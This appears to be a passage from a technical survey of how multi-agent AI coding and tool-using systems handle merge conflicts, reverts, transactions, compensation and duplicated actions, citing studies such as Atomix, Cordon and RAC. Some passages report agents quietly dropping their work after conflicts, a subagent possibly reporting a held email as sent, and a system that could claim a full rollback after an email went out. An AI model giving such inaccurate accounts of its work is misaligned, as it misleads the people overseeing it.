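*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. Git detects textual conflicts. A build conflict goes undetected by Git but stops the program from compiling, as the missing function would in many languages. Neither Git nor the compiler detects a semantic conflict. For example, one agent might change a function to return prices in cents while another writes code that expects dollars. Only a test that covers both changes, or a careful reader, would catch this.

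Private copies don't prevent data loss in the Legacy example either. Even if each subagent has its own copy of the customer export and the database, deleting the export doesn't overlap with overwriting the plans, so both changes merge. The old values are then lost when the company deletes the copies. Keeping the copies for a few days after a merge would be an easy precaution.

### Reverting one agent's work after the merge

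After the merge, deleting an agent's copy no longer undoes its changes. The usual way to undo them in Git is a revert, a new commit that removes the changes an earlier one made. Git calculates the revert with the same merge rule, where $b$ is the version just after the unwanted commit, $x$ is the current version, and $y$ is the version just before the unwanted commit.

A revert can therefore miss the same problems as a merge. Git reports a conflict if a later agent has edited the same lines. But if that agent has only used the unwanted code from somewhere else, the revert goes through and breaks the program. For instance, if one agent adds a discount function and another then calls it from the invoice page, reverting the first agent's commit removes the function but leaves the call.

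Whoever reverts the commit has to find the later work that depends on it. Git records which commits came before each version, but not which files an agent read. Private copies narrow the search, because an agent's work can depend on the unwanted change only if the agent's copy included it or the agent heard about it in a message or summary. This helps less in a long run where agents keep updating their copies, since almost any later commit could then depend on the change.

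Reverting a whole merged branch creates another problem, because Git still records the branch as merged. If the subagent fixes its mistake on that branch and the orchestrator merges it again, Git brings in the fix but not the work that the revert removed. The orchestrator first has to revert the revert or add the work again as new commits. It can avoid this by adding each subagent's work to the project as a single commit. If it also runs the tests after each addition, it can see which earlier versions worked.

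### How often agents' changes conflict

Changes to the same lines usually complicate reverts as well as merges, so merge conflicts roughly indicate how hard it would be to separate agents' work. Xu and colleagues studied pull requests (proposals to merge a branch into a project) that coding agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. They picked one pair of requests open at the same time from each of 747 projects, and could replay the merge for 716 pairs.

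Conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs of requests from the same agent product (19.8%) and 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%). About 27% of the conflict reports involved a file that one agent had changed and the other had deleted. In another 15%, both agents had created a file with the same name but different contents.

Xu and colleagues counted only textual conflicts, so the share of pairs that wouldn't work together is probably higher. But some pairs may have been rival attempts at the same task that nobody meant to merge together. The requests also may not have come from one orchestrator, which could divide the work to avoid overlaps.

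Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tried to merge 107,026 agent-written pull requests into their target branches, and 27.67% conflicted. The rate was about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25. This suggests that subagents should merge small pieces of work often, although larger pull requests may also have waited longer while the project changed. The sample contains only unmerged pull requests, so the 27.67% doesn't apply to agents' pull requests in general.

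The number of agents matters too. If $N$ agents each pick one of $K$ files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is

$$1 - \prod_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right)$$

*AgentRoom* uses this formula to estimate a 20% chance for two agents and five files, and a 37% chance for ten agents and 100 files. The true chance is probably higher, because agents with related tasks tend to need the same files.

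### Separate copies compared with a shared workspace

STORM, which rejects a write if any file the agent has read is out of date, keeps all its agents in one workspace. Besides the benchmark of 16 repositories, in which agents fill in missing code, Liu and colleagues used one in which agents write code to reproduce research papers and an AI judge grades it. The scores are average percentages:

| Model | Repositories: one agent | Repositories: worktrees | Repositories: STORM | Papers: one agent | Papers: worktrees | Papers: STORM |
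|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 55.8 | 66.5 |

Worktrees did worse than STORM in every comparison, and worse than a single agent in four of six. In the repository runs with Sonnet, worktrees also cost about three times as much as a single agent.

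The problem seems concentrated in projects whose parts depend heavily on one another. With Sonnet, worktrees scored 82.1 and 89.0 on repositories with low and medium dependence, but only 36.3 on those with high dependence, where STORM scored 70.9 and a single agent 59.5. This evidence is limited because it covers only 16 repositories. The measure of dependence also partly reflected how often a manager agent rejected work, so it may have selected runs that were already going badly.

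In one run with worktrees, four agents worked on a repository called jinja, and the manager discovered that they relied on the same file only when it reviewed the merge. It rejected one agent's work because of a conflict, and the agent had to redo the task in a second round. With STORM, the manager noticed the connection while dividing the work, so it gave two related files to one agent and postponed the tasks that depended on them. But dividing the work by file isn't enough on its own. With four agents under STORM, 91.4% of the tasks covered a single file, and half still showed signs of depending on other tasks.

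*AgentRoom* tested a much cruder way of combining copies. Two Sonnet agents built a financial ledger in separate folders, and a program then combined the files, keeping the later version whenever two had the same name. An AI judge scored the results 0.456 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.544 for a single agent and 0.669 for two agents that shared a workspace and claimed files before editing them. In the combined folders, one agent's main server file silently replaced the other's. Git would have reported a conflict, so the result is stronger evidence against careless merging than against private copies.

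### Copies that merge themselves

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure whose copies can change independently. Copies that have received the same updates have equivalent states, even if the updates arrived in different orders (Almeida, 2023, *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*). Letia, Preguiça and Shapiro (2009), in *CRDTs*, achieve this by making all concurrent operations commute. For example, if two agents insert text at the same place in a shared file, every copy keeps both insertions in the same order.

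*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used such a structure to let up to five agents write one program together. One agent first wrote an outline with gaps. To claim a gap, another agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds for the copies to synchronise, and checked that its name was still there. No merge failed in 600 runs comparing parallel and sequential work on six small web-interface tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Parallel work ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower, partly because the parallel agents wrote much more code on some tasks.

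The merged text could still contain contradictions, such as two declarations of the same name. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5–10% had semantic conflicts, but also gave rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same thing, so the true rate is unclear.

Such a structure removes the main advantage of private copies for undo. Each change reaches the other agents within a fraction of a second, so there is hardly any time when deleting a copy would be enough. CodeCRDT's design requires that no rollback ever invalidate finished work. Removing one agent's contribution later would require selective undo, with all the difficulties that Prakash and Knister found in group text editors.

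Replicated structures may be better suited to the records that agents use to coordinate. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a task tracker for agents that keeps an append-only record of events in Git. Two agents can add events at the same time without damaging each other's, and agents can reserve tasks to avoid duplicating work.

### Large coding runs in practice

Developers have used private copies in much larger runs than these experiments. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The finished compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

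There was no orchestrator. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment, with its own copy of the repository:

1. The agent claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second one choose another.
2. The agent did the work in its own copy.
3. It fetched the other agents' changes, merged them with its own, sent the result to the shared repository and removed its claim.

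Merge conflicts were frequent, but according to Carlini the agents could resolve them. Changes that merged cleanly but broke something were harder to deal with. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to block such commits. Late fixes and features still frequently broke existing functionality.

Claiming tasks also stopped helping when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel. This was one large task, so all 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one, so that different agents ran into different bugs. Afterwards, the agents still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

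Carlini's account describes repairs and better tests, but no case of anyone reverting one agent's merged work. Repairing rather than reverting may have been right for a compiler, where a good test suite can show whether a repair worked.

Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at the same time on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. Liu and colleagues, in their summary of this work, write that optimistic control worked better than locks but wasn't enough without a hierarchy to divide the tasks. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, writes that in the final system planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Lin later reports, in *Towards self-driving codebases*,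 that a system for thousands of agents ran for a week and made most of the commits to an experimental web browser. Cursor didn't intend the browser for use outside the company and expected flaws in its code, so it could accept errors that a bank, for example, could not.

### Live systems and wasted work

Private copies help only with state that can be copied. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that discarding a BranchFS copy doesn't undo anything an agent has sent over a network, which would include its changes to a live cluster. They suggest holding such actions until the agent's work is accepted, and dropping them if it isn't. As with any held message, this fails when the agent needs the reply before it can continue.

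Live data also keeps changing after the copy is made, so replacing a shop's database with an agent's branch would lose recent orders, just as restoring an old backup would. But the agent can still use the branch to rehearse its changes. Once someone has approved the result, a program can make the same changes to the live database, after checking that nothing the agent relied on has changed.

Another objection is that throwing away a copy also throws away work that somebody has paid for. Escriva raises it in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, a report for the database company Chroma about its own product. Chroma's agents read batches of company data and update a shared wiki, and one batch can take several minutes. A database can rerun an aborted transaction in milliseconds, but an agent has to search and reason again, which takes minutes and uses more tokens.

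An early version of the product used Git to resolve conflicts. Escriva describes eight calls in which an agent gave up on a write. In three, the agent gave up after repeated conflicts, and in four, because the page had changed since the agent read it. In the other, the agent correctly concluded that its write was unnecessary. These cases show that agents may respond to a conflict by quietly leaving their work out, but eight cases are too few to show how often this happened.

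Chroma's replacement, Fission, never rolls anything back. An agent locks each page when it first reads it. If an agent with an older batch needs a page that an agent with a newer batch has locked, the newer one has to stop, release its locks and start again later. Its edits stay in place, and when it restarts, it sees them and works out what remains to be done. To make this safe, the agents plan their edits so that the wiki makes sense wherever they stop, for instance by adding a page's content before any links to it.

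Escriva does not compare Fission's cost or quality with those of a system that rolls back, so it is unclear how much Fission saves. A system can also discard a change but keep the reasoning behind it. An orchestrator can keep the rejected branch and show it to the next agent, as SwarmResearch's design allows, or return the conflict to the same agent while the task is still in its context, as STORM does. Reading an earlier attempt should usually take much less work than producing it again.

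Fission's approach suits a wiki because half of a batch's facts are still useful without the other half. In contrast, half of a code change may not compile, and half of a transfer between accounts loses money. Chroma also assumes that the edits are valid, and argues that removing a valid edit is worse than leaving it. If a batch turns out to contain false information, other agents may already have used it in further pages. The wiki's source labels would help someone find the passages that came directly from that batch, but not necessarily the conclusions that other agents drew from them.

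## Experiments with transactions and compensation around tool calls

An agent can't make a private copy of an airline's bookings or a customer's inbox. To handle actions on systems like these, several research groups have built programs that sit between agents and their tools. These programs can hold back irreversible calls and compensate for the others if the task fails.

The most extensive tests are of a program called Atomix. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out that agent frameworks usually treat a call as settled once the tool replies. By then a booking may have been made or an email sent, even if the rest of the task later fails.

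### How Atomix settles a group of calls

Suppose an agent reserves a hotel, a rental car and a flight, and then emails the traveller a confirmation. Atomix treats these four calls as one transaction. Developers decide which calls belong together, and a typical transaction covers one phase of work in which an agent reads, plans and acts. It goes through four stages:

1. Each call passes through an adapter, a short piece of code that records what the call reads, what it may change and whether anyone can reverse it.
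2. Once all the calls have returned, the orchestrator seals the transaction. Its footprint is now complete, and Atomix aborts it if another call tries to join.
3. The sealed transaction waits until no earlier transaction can still change anything in its footprint.
4. Atomix commits the transaction or aborts it.

To manage the wait, Atomix numbers operations in order. A transaction's number $e(T)$ is that of its latest recorded read or effect. Each resource $r$, such as a particular hotel reservation, has a marker called a frontier. The orchestrator moves a frontier up to a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has committed or aborted. If $R(T)$ is the transaction's footprint, it can commit only when

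$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T)$$

A transaction about one hotel therefore doesn't have to wait for work on another. Before committing, Atomix also checks whether anything the transaction read has changed, as in optimistic concurrency control. If so, Atomix aborts the transaction and the agent tries again with the new values.

| Call | What happens when the agent makes it | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
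|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the hotel, car or flight | Atomix makes the reservation and returns the real confirmation | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it, possibly for a fee |
| Send the email | Atomix holds the call and replies that the email is in a queue | Atomix sends the email | Atomix deletes the email |

If all three reservations succeed, the agent asks to send the email and receives the reply about the queue. The orchestrator then seals the transaction, and when the frontiers reach the transaction's number, Atomix sends the email. If a second agent has meanwhile started to change the hotel reservation, its transaction can't commit until the first one has finished.

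If the hotel and car reservations succeed but the flight has sold out, Atomix cancels the car and then the hotel, and deletes the unsent confirmation email. If the hotel refuses to cancel, Atomix marks the transaction as unresolved so that a person can deal with it. In a test where Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail 30% of the time, Atomix applied this mark correctly in all 600 trials.

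As in any saga, other people can see the reservations before the transaction commits, and may lose a room to a booking that Atomix later cancels. Atomix also doesn't help with mistakes found after the commit.

### Recovery when tool calls fail

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Their test program made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before taking effect, some took effect but lost their reply, and others timed out or arrived twice. A task ended cleanly if the agent completed it and left no duplicates, unwanted effects or failed compensations. They also used web-browsing tasks with GPT-5 and desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.

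One of the rival methods was checkpoint replay, which saves the state of the workflow and repeats the calls from there after a failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended cleanly at two rates of failure per call:

| Method | Shop, 10% | Shop, 30% | Web, 30% | Desktop, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73 | 57 | 57 | 37 |
| Checkpoint replay | 63 | 53 | 53 | 37 |
| Locks with a log for rollback | 33 | 3 | 48 | 32 |
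| Try-confirm-cancel | 40 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Compensation alone | 37 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Optimistic control | 23 | 7 | 22 | 9 |
| No protection | 27 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

On the shop tasks with 30% failures, Atomix beat checkpoint replay by one task out of 30. In a larger comparison with 10% failures, Atomix finished 67 of 114 trials cleanly and checkpoint replay 61, a difference that chance could explain. The other methods did far worse on the shop tasks, but locks with a log came fairly close on the web and desktop tasks.

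Most methods finished only six of ten shop tasks even without injected faults, so some of the failures were probably ordinary model mistakes. *UndoBench* (2026) tries to separate these mistakes from failures to recover. Its 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios are designed to show whether an agent that can do a task can also recover when an outside fault interrupts it.

The pattern of faults also matters. When Mohammadi and colleagues made failures come in groups of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix finished 67% of tasks cleanly, compared with 60% for an agent with no protection. Real services often fail in bursts, such as during an outage, so the large gaps in the table may overstate what most users would gain.

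### Emails that should not go out

Checkpoint replay does much worse when a task includes an irreversible action. Mohammadi and colleagues set up a workflow that ends by sending an email and made it abort 100 times for each of five reasons. The email should have stayed unsent in all 500 trials.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, with code written for email | 0 |
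| Locks with a log, with code written for email | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of trials where the email was wanted, so Atomix didn't succeed just by blocking everything.

For each reason to abort, a method either stopped all 100 emails or let them all out. Checkpoint replay let them out after tool failures and timeouts, when it repeated calls that had already gone out. Compensation on its own stopped the emails only when a check vetoed the transaction before it committed. The totals therefore show which situations a method covers, but not how many unwanted emails a company would send, which depends on how often each situation arises.

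Two of the rivals matched Atomix once the researchers had written special code for the email tool. Try-confirm-cancel needed about 50 lines and locks with a log needed about 30, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. So Atomix's advantage on this test is that it needs less work for each tool, which also leaves fewer chances to forget a tool.

Atomix still depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers labelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, Atomix didn't hold the call back, and 300 emails went out. They also tested other errors in the adapters, with 200 trials for each. Adapters that listed too few of the items a call touches led to 66 conflicting results, while adapters that listed too many caused none but led to more waiting. Waghmare and Sufi's review of their own registry suggests that correct labels may be hard to get.

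Every call must also pass through an adapter. An agent with a general command line can send an email or change a file in ways Atomix doesn't detect, which is why CoAgent doesn't let agents use one.

### Several agents changing the same order

Mohammadi and colleagues also had several agents work on one shop order, with some trying to cancel it and others to change its address. GPT-4o-mini did the planning between reading the order and writing to it. Without protection, four agents produced three conflicting results per run and eight agents produced seven. A lock that covered only a single call didn't help, because the conflict arises while an agent is planning, between calls. Neither Atomix nor a lock on the whole workflow produced any conflicting results, but the lock made agents wait even when they were working on different orders. In a simulation with 64 agents on separate orders, each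 task waited 2.4 seconds with one global lock and not at all with Atomix's separate frontiers.

Another test combined conflicts, faults and an irreversible confirmation. At the 30% fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 62% to 63% for optimistic control, try-confirm-cancel and a lock on the whole workflow. These four methods are too close to rank. For the other methods, 17% to 25% of runs were clean. In a version with a real model and fewer faults, Atomix's agents still waited 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for agents using the workflow lock.

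Atomix may have a gap in how it handles cascades. In the quota example, if A's transaction aborts after B has read 120, B should start again. But in the published pseudocode, an item's version number goes up only when a transaction commits, so B would apparently pass the check for outdated reads and commit a decision based on 120. Mohammadi and colleagues say their design prevents this kind of read between transactions that use Atomix, so the actual program may handle it elsewhere. Raising the version number after an abort as well would be a simple fix.

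The results have other limits:

- All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may recover from more faults on their own, although no model can take back a sent email.
- The researchers rebuilt the rival methods inside their own test program, so the results don't show how complete commercial systems would perform.
- Atomix runs as a single process of about 2,000 lines. Only small component tests cover its behaviour after a crash, and it can't yet coordinate agents across several machines.
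- The orchestrator has to move the frontiers correctly. When the researchers moved them too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order.

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) notes that systems for undoing agents' actions tend to keep the recovery record inside the program that wrote it. An orchestrator that hands work to another company's agents would therefore need a way to share these records.

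### Compensation planned by a model or taken from a log

Atomix relies on developers to provide a cancellation for each reversible tool. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives more of this work to language models. A model drafts a travel plan, the user approves it, and the system turns it into a saga in which every booking has a matching cancellation. The system also records which bookings depend on which. If a booking fails, it uses this record to choose what to cancel, then replans the affected part of the trip. Separate agents with short contexts check that the new plan still meets the user's requirements.

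Chang and Geng tested the idea in March 2025 on four planning problems. In one, friends were travelling to a wedding when an accident tripled driving times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1, working without SagaLLM, wrote a new schedule in which Pat, a driver, left for the airport at about one o'clock, even though Pat had already arrived there at 12:40 in the original schedule. A model that loses track of what has happened can't compensate for it correctly, so there is good reason to keep a log outside the model's context, as SagaLLM does. However, the problems involved only schedules, with no real bookings to cancel. Chang and Geng also relax the requirement that concurrent workflows stay isolated, and they report no test with concurrent agents.

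Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, move recovery out of the prompt and into an ordinary program. RAC logs every tool call along with its inputs and outputs. When a call fails, RAC responds in this order:

1. It retries the call if the fault looks temporary.
2. It looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and compensates for each call. To cancel a flight, for example, it passes the confirmation number from the log to the airline's cancellation tool.
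4. It tells the agent what failed and what it has undone.

The most relevant test was a group booking. An agent had to book flights for three people one at a time, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all of these methods failed in all three runs.

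Three runs are too few to rank the methods. RAC follows a fixed procedure, but in this test it relied on a model to work out which tool cancels which and what inputs the cancelling tool needs. Perera and colleagues attribute the worse results with GPT-5.4 to hallucination. With the weaker model, RAC also made 15 compensating calls, far more than the two cancellations a run needed, perhaps because the agent kept booking again after each rollback. RAC lets developers specify the pairs of tools themselves, which avoids some of the guesswork.

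RAC handles irreversible actions badly. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. It would therefore send an email, skip it during the rollback, and could then report that it had undone everything. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification, since printing text has no inverse either and an error message each time would be a nuisance. Labels like those in Atomix would let RAC distinguish actions that leave nothing to undo from actions that can't be undone.

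RAC always rolls back everything in its log. Each agent has its own log, which wouldn't show that another subagent had already used one of the bookings. Perera and colleagues report no test with concurrent agents.

Perera and colleagues also found that SagaLLM could get stuck replanning. In a scheduling task with a permanent fault, it made ten new plans, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. With real bookings, each compensation might have cost a cancellation fee. The published SagaLLM code had failed to run, though, so they got this result from a version they had modified.

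### Deciding whether to keep the work

A tool call can succeed and still do the wrong thing. In one test, Atomix on its own committed all 22 deliberately invalid transactions, but it committed none with a check added before the commit. Other systems make such checks central to their design.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use a measure of how badly a cloud service is doing. STRATUS has separate agents to detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo a failed repair. It calculates severity as

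$$\mu = w_1 \cdot \text{alerts} + w_2 \cdot \text{broken service agreements} + w_3 \cdot \text{lost capacity}$$

where the weights $w$ are positive. The repair agent records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them.

STRATUS keeps the repair agent's actions on a stack, where each entry contains the earlier state of whatever the action changed. The undo agent restores these states, starting with the most recent, and makes no decisions itself. STRATUS rejects actions it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

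Chen and colleagues prove that severity after each repair attempt is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the fault. In one of their examples, an attempt to install a faulty program raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Customers would still notice the worse service before the undo. The proof assumes that undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS enforces the second condition with a lock, its only concurrency control. If a second agent could change the same service, restoring an old state from the stack might also erase that agent's work.

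STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of cloud-repair problems. Chen and colleagues credit much of this improvement to STRATUS's ability to undo a failed attempt and try another. The result is useful for agents that take turns, but STRATUS never had to undo one agent's changes while another agent was making changes.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar rule to data analysis. Its ACID-Agent works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If a check fails, the system discards the file changes and removes the failed attempt from the agent's memory, keeping only feedback for the next try.

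Some of the checks use a second, much smaller model. Its confidence in a piece of text with $n$ tokens, or word fragments, is

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it gives to token $i$. The system compares its confidence in important lines of code with and without the evidence from the data. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may rest on a guess, and the agent tries again.

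On 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6 and Claude Code scored 64.0, both using the same Qwen model. With a stronger model, the scores were closer, at 77.4 and 74.2. In one of the six subject areas, ACID-Agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when Sun and colleagues let failed attempts stay in its files and memory. This is some of the clearest evidence that a complete undo should cover an agent's memory, although it comes from a small share of the tasks. Sun and colleagues also describe ways to isolate agents that work at the same time, but they didn't test them and call this an open problem.

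Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks an entire task before releasing any of its file changes or messages. The paper gives the example of an agent that reads logs containing a password-like key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each call looks reasonable by itself, but together they might leak the key. Cordon keeps file changes in a separate copy, holds messages in an outbox and records which results came from which. At the end of the task, it checks all of this against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and company policy, then either releases everything or discards it.

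The researchers built 45 workflows that each contained a hidden violation. An ordinary agent let all 45 take effect. Versions of existing safeguards stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows covered the kinds of risk Cordon was designed to catch, so it might miss others. In the Legacy example, Cordon could have held back the emails about the new plan, but it could have accounted for the promise to customers only if someone had written it into the policy or remembered it when asked for approval.

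In a separate test of 15 failed runs, Cordon restored the files well enough for work to continue in all 15. A standard Git reset did so in none, because it left new files behind. Adding a command to delete those files made the reset work in 12 runs, and file permissions caused the other three failures. None of Cordon's reported tests involved concurrent agents.

| System | What leads to an undo | What happens to an irreversible call | Tests with concurrent agents |
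|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | A failed call, an outdated read or a failed check | Waits for the commit | Yes, up to eight with a real model |
| Cordon | A failed check of the whole task | Waits for the check | None reported |
| RAC | A failed call, once retries and alternatives fail | Goes ahead | None reported |
| SagaLLM | A failed booking or check | No general way to hold it back | None reported |
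| STRATUS | Higher severity after a repair | STRATUS refuses or replaces it | No, because only one agent writes at a time |
| ACID-Agent | An error or low confidence | Not tested | No, although the design covers them |

Atomix is thus the only one of these systems with direct evidence about agents that interfere with each other. Evidence from real use is even scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and identified only one study of agent applications in production.

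### The cost of holding actions back

Holding an action until the end of a task prevents some mistakes that no compensation could repair, but waiting for approval slows the task. In Cordon's tests, the average workflow took 25.6 seconds with no protection and 31.4 seconds, or 23% longer, when every request for approval was granted. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, Cordon was faster than the unprotected agent, partly because it needed fewer calls to the model. Approvals added about 12 seconds per workflow, and would add far more if the approver were busy.

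Approval also protects a company only if the person asked is willing to refuse. In the setting where every request was approved, Cordon made 45 requests across its 45 risky workflows, so each violation could still go ahead after a delay. Frequent requests for harmless work might encourage people to approve everything. Checking a whole task at once, as Cordon does, could reduce interruptions and gives the person more information for each decision.

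Agents can also block each other. Under Atomix, if an agent hangs before its transaction finishes, later transactions that touch the same resources can't commit until the orchestrator aborts it. In a test where the frontier never moved, all 200 transactions stayed blocked. A short time limit would release the others sooner, but it would also abort agents that were only slow. CoAgent has a similar problem because an irreversible call has to wait for every agent with an earlier rank.

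The placeholder reply creates a different kind of risk, because an agent's next step may need the real reply. When Atomix returns a placeholder for a queued email, the agent can usually carry on with other work, but it can't if the next step needs something like a payment's reference number. Developers could end the transaction after the payment and put the next step in a new one, but they could then no longer cancel the payment if that step failed.

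A subagent might also report the email as sent. If the orchestrator passes this on, other subagents could act on it before Atomix aborts the transaction and deletes the email. Atomix reports the final outcome to the orchestrator, but it couldn't identify which subagents had relied on the earlier report unless its records included those messages. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents misunderstand placeholder replies. Researchers could do so by giving the same agents the same tasks with real replies and with placeholders.

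Holding actions back doesn't guarantee that they all succeed together either. If a transaction contains two irreversible calls and the second keeps failing after the first has run, Atomix can only stop and record what happened.

The length of the hold therefore determines which mistakes can be caught. In the Legacy example, the company remembered its promise an hour after the run, so a hold that ended with the subagents' work would have been too short. Keeping the whole transaction open for another hour would have given someone time to notice, but it would have blocked later transactions on the same customer records. It might be better to commit the database changes, keep the old values, and hold only the emails for the extra hour. The company could then have restored the old plans, provided no later changes depended on the new ones, and the customers would never have received the email.

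## Experiments and bug reports on duplicated external actions

Suppose a customer's payment fails, and an orchestrator assigns three subagents to it. One checks the billing account, one updates the support ticket and one reviews the subscription. Each finds that nobody has told the customer and sends an email. The customer gets three emails because the subagents had no information about each other's planned actions.

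A single agent can also send the same email twice. It may get no reply and try again, or the harness may return it to a checkpoint from before it sent the first one.

Both kinds of duplicate are easy to miss. When the subagents work in parallel, each one's log contains a single ordinary email. After an agent returns to a checkpoint, its conversation contains only the second email.

There is little evidence on how often parallel work causes duplicates. Lyu and colleagues cite an audit of over 200 multi-agent runs that traced more than a third of failures to poor alignment between agents, including cases where agents acted on the same resource unaware of each other. That category covers much more than duplicated actions, so it gives no rate for them. Carlini's 16 compiler agents all fixed the same bug, which wasted work but still left one program, whereas duplicate emails or payments don't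 merge into one.

### Idempotency keys

When a request repeats an idempotency key, a service that accepts these keys returns the stored result of the first request. The payment company Stripe does this for 24 hours, according to Nylas' developer guide *Handle duplicate webhook deliveries*. Stripe rejects a repeated key if the request details have changed, according to Li (2026) in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*.

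A key therefore works only if it stays the same whenever the intended action is the same. Suppose each of the three subagents sends its email, gets no reply even though the email has gone out, and tries once more. The number of emails depends on how the harness or the model chooses the keys:

| Key | Most emails the customer can get | Most emails if the harness then restores the orchestrator, which starts three new subagents |
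|---|---|---|
| A new one for each call | 6 | 12 |
| One per subagent | 3 | 6 |
| One for the task of notifying this customer | 1 | 1 |

The last column covers the case where the new subagents get new identifiers, the task keeps its old identifier, and the email service still has the key stored.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before retrying it. It calculates the key as

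$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{type of action}, \text{content}, \text{time period})$$

where the hash turns its inputs into a short code. The wrapper reuses this key for its own retries, which protects a single agent from a lost reply. But three subagents would get three keys, because each has a different identifier. Their emails would probably also differ in wording, and an agent that repeated its work later could fall into a new time period. Any one of these differences is enough to produce a new key.

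AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends calculating keys from an operation's inputs and passing the parent workflow's key, or one derived from it, to later steps. Passing down a key is more useful for subagents, since their inputs may vary even when their purpose doesn't.

If the task includes both a notice about the failed payment and a later receipt, a single key for the whole task won't work, because each email needs its own. Nylas combines the event's identifier with the action's name, which would give the two emails different keys. A service with Stripe's rule would also reject the second and third subagents' emails if they were worded differently from the first. The customer would still get only one email, but the subagents would have to treat the error as a sign that another subagent had already written, and not try again with a new key. It would be simpler for the orchestrator to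 assign the notification to one subagent.

### Retries after an unclear reply

Li tested what agents do when they can't tell whether an action happened. Nine recent models carried out office tasks, such as charging customers and announcing software releases, on six simulated services. A program made calls fail in set ways and recorded every real effect in a log the agents couldn't see. In most of the 25,930 trials, the agents were told to make each action happen exactly once.

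Checking for an earlier action before repeating it works well if that action has already taken effect. When only the reply was lost, the stronger models created duplicates in 0.5% of trials, because they usually checked first. When the first request was still on its way, the same models created duplicates in 56% of trials, because they checked, found nothing, and sent another request shortly before the first one took effect.

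Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this for a service without keys. Consider two possible cases after a timeout. In one, the request is lost for good. In the other, it takes effect after a delay $\delta$. Suppose an agent always completes the task in the first case within time $T$. To do so, it must send the request again. If new effects take a further time $\lambda$ to appear in searches and

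$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then every search gives the same answer in both cases until the agent has sent its second request. It therefore sends one in the second case as well, and both take effect.

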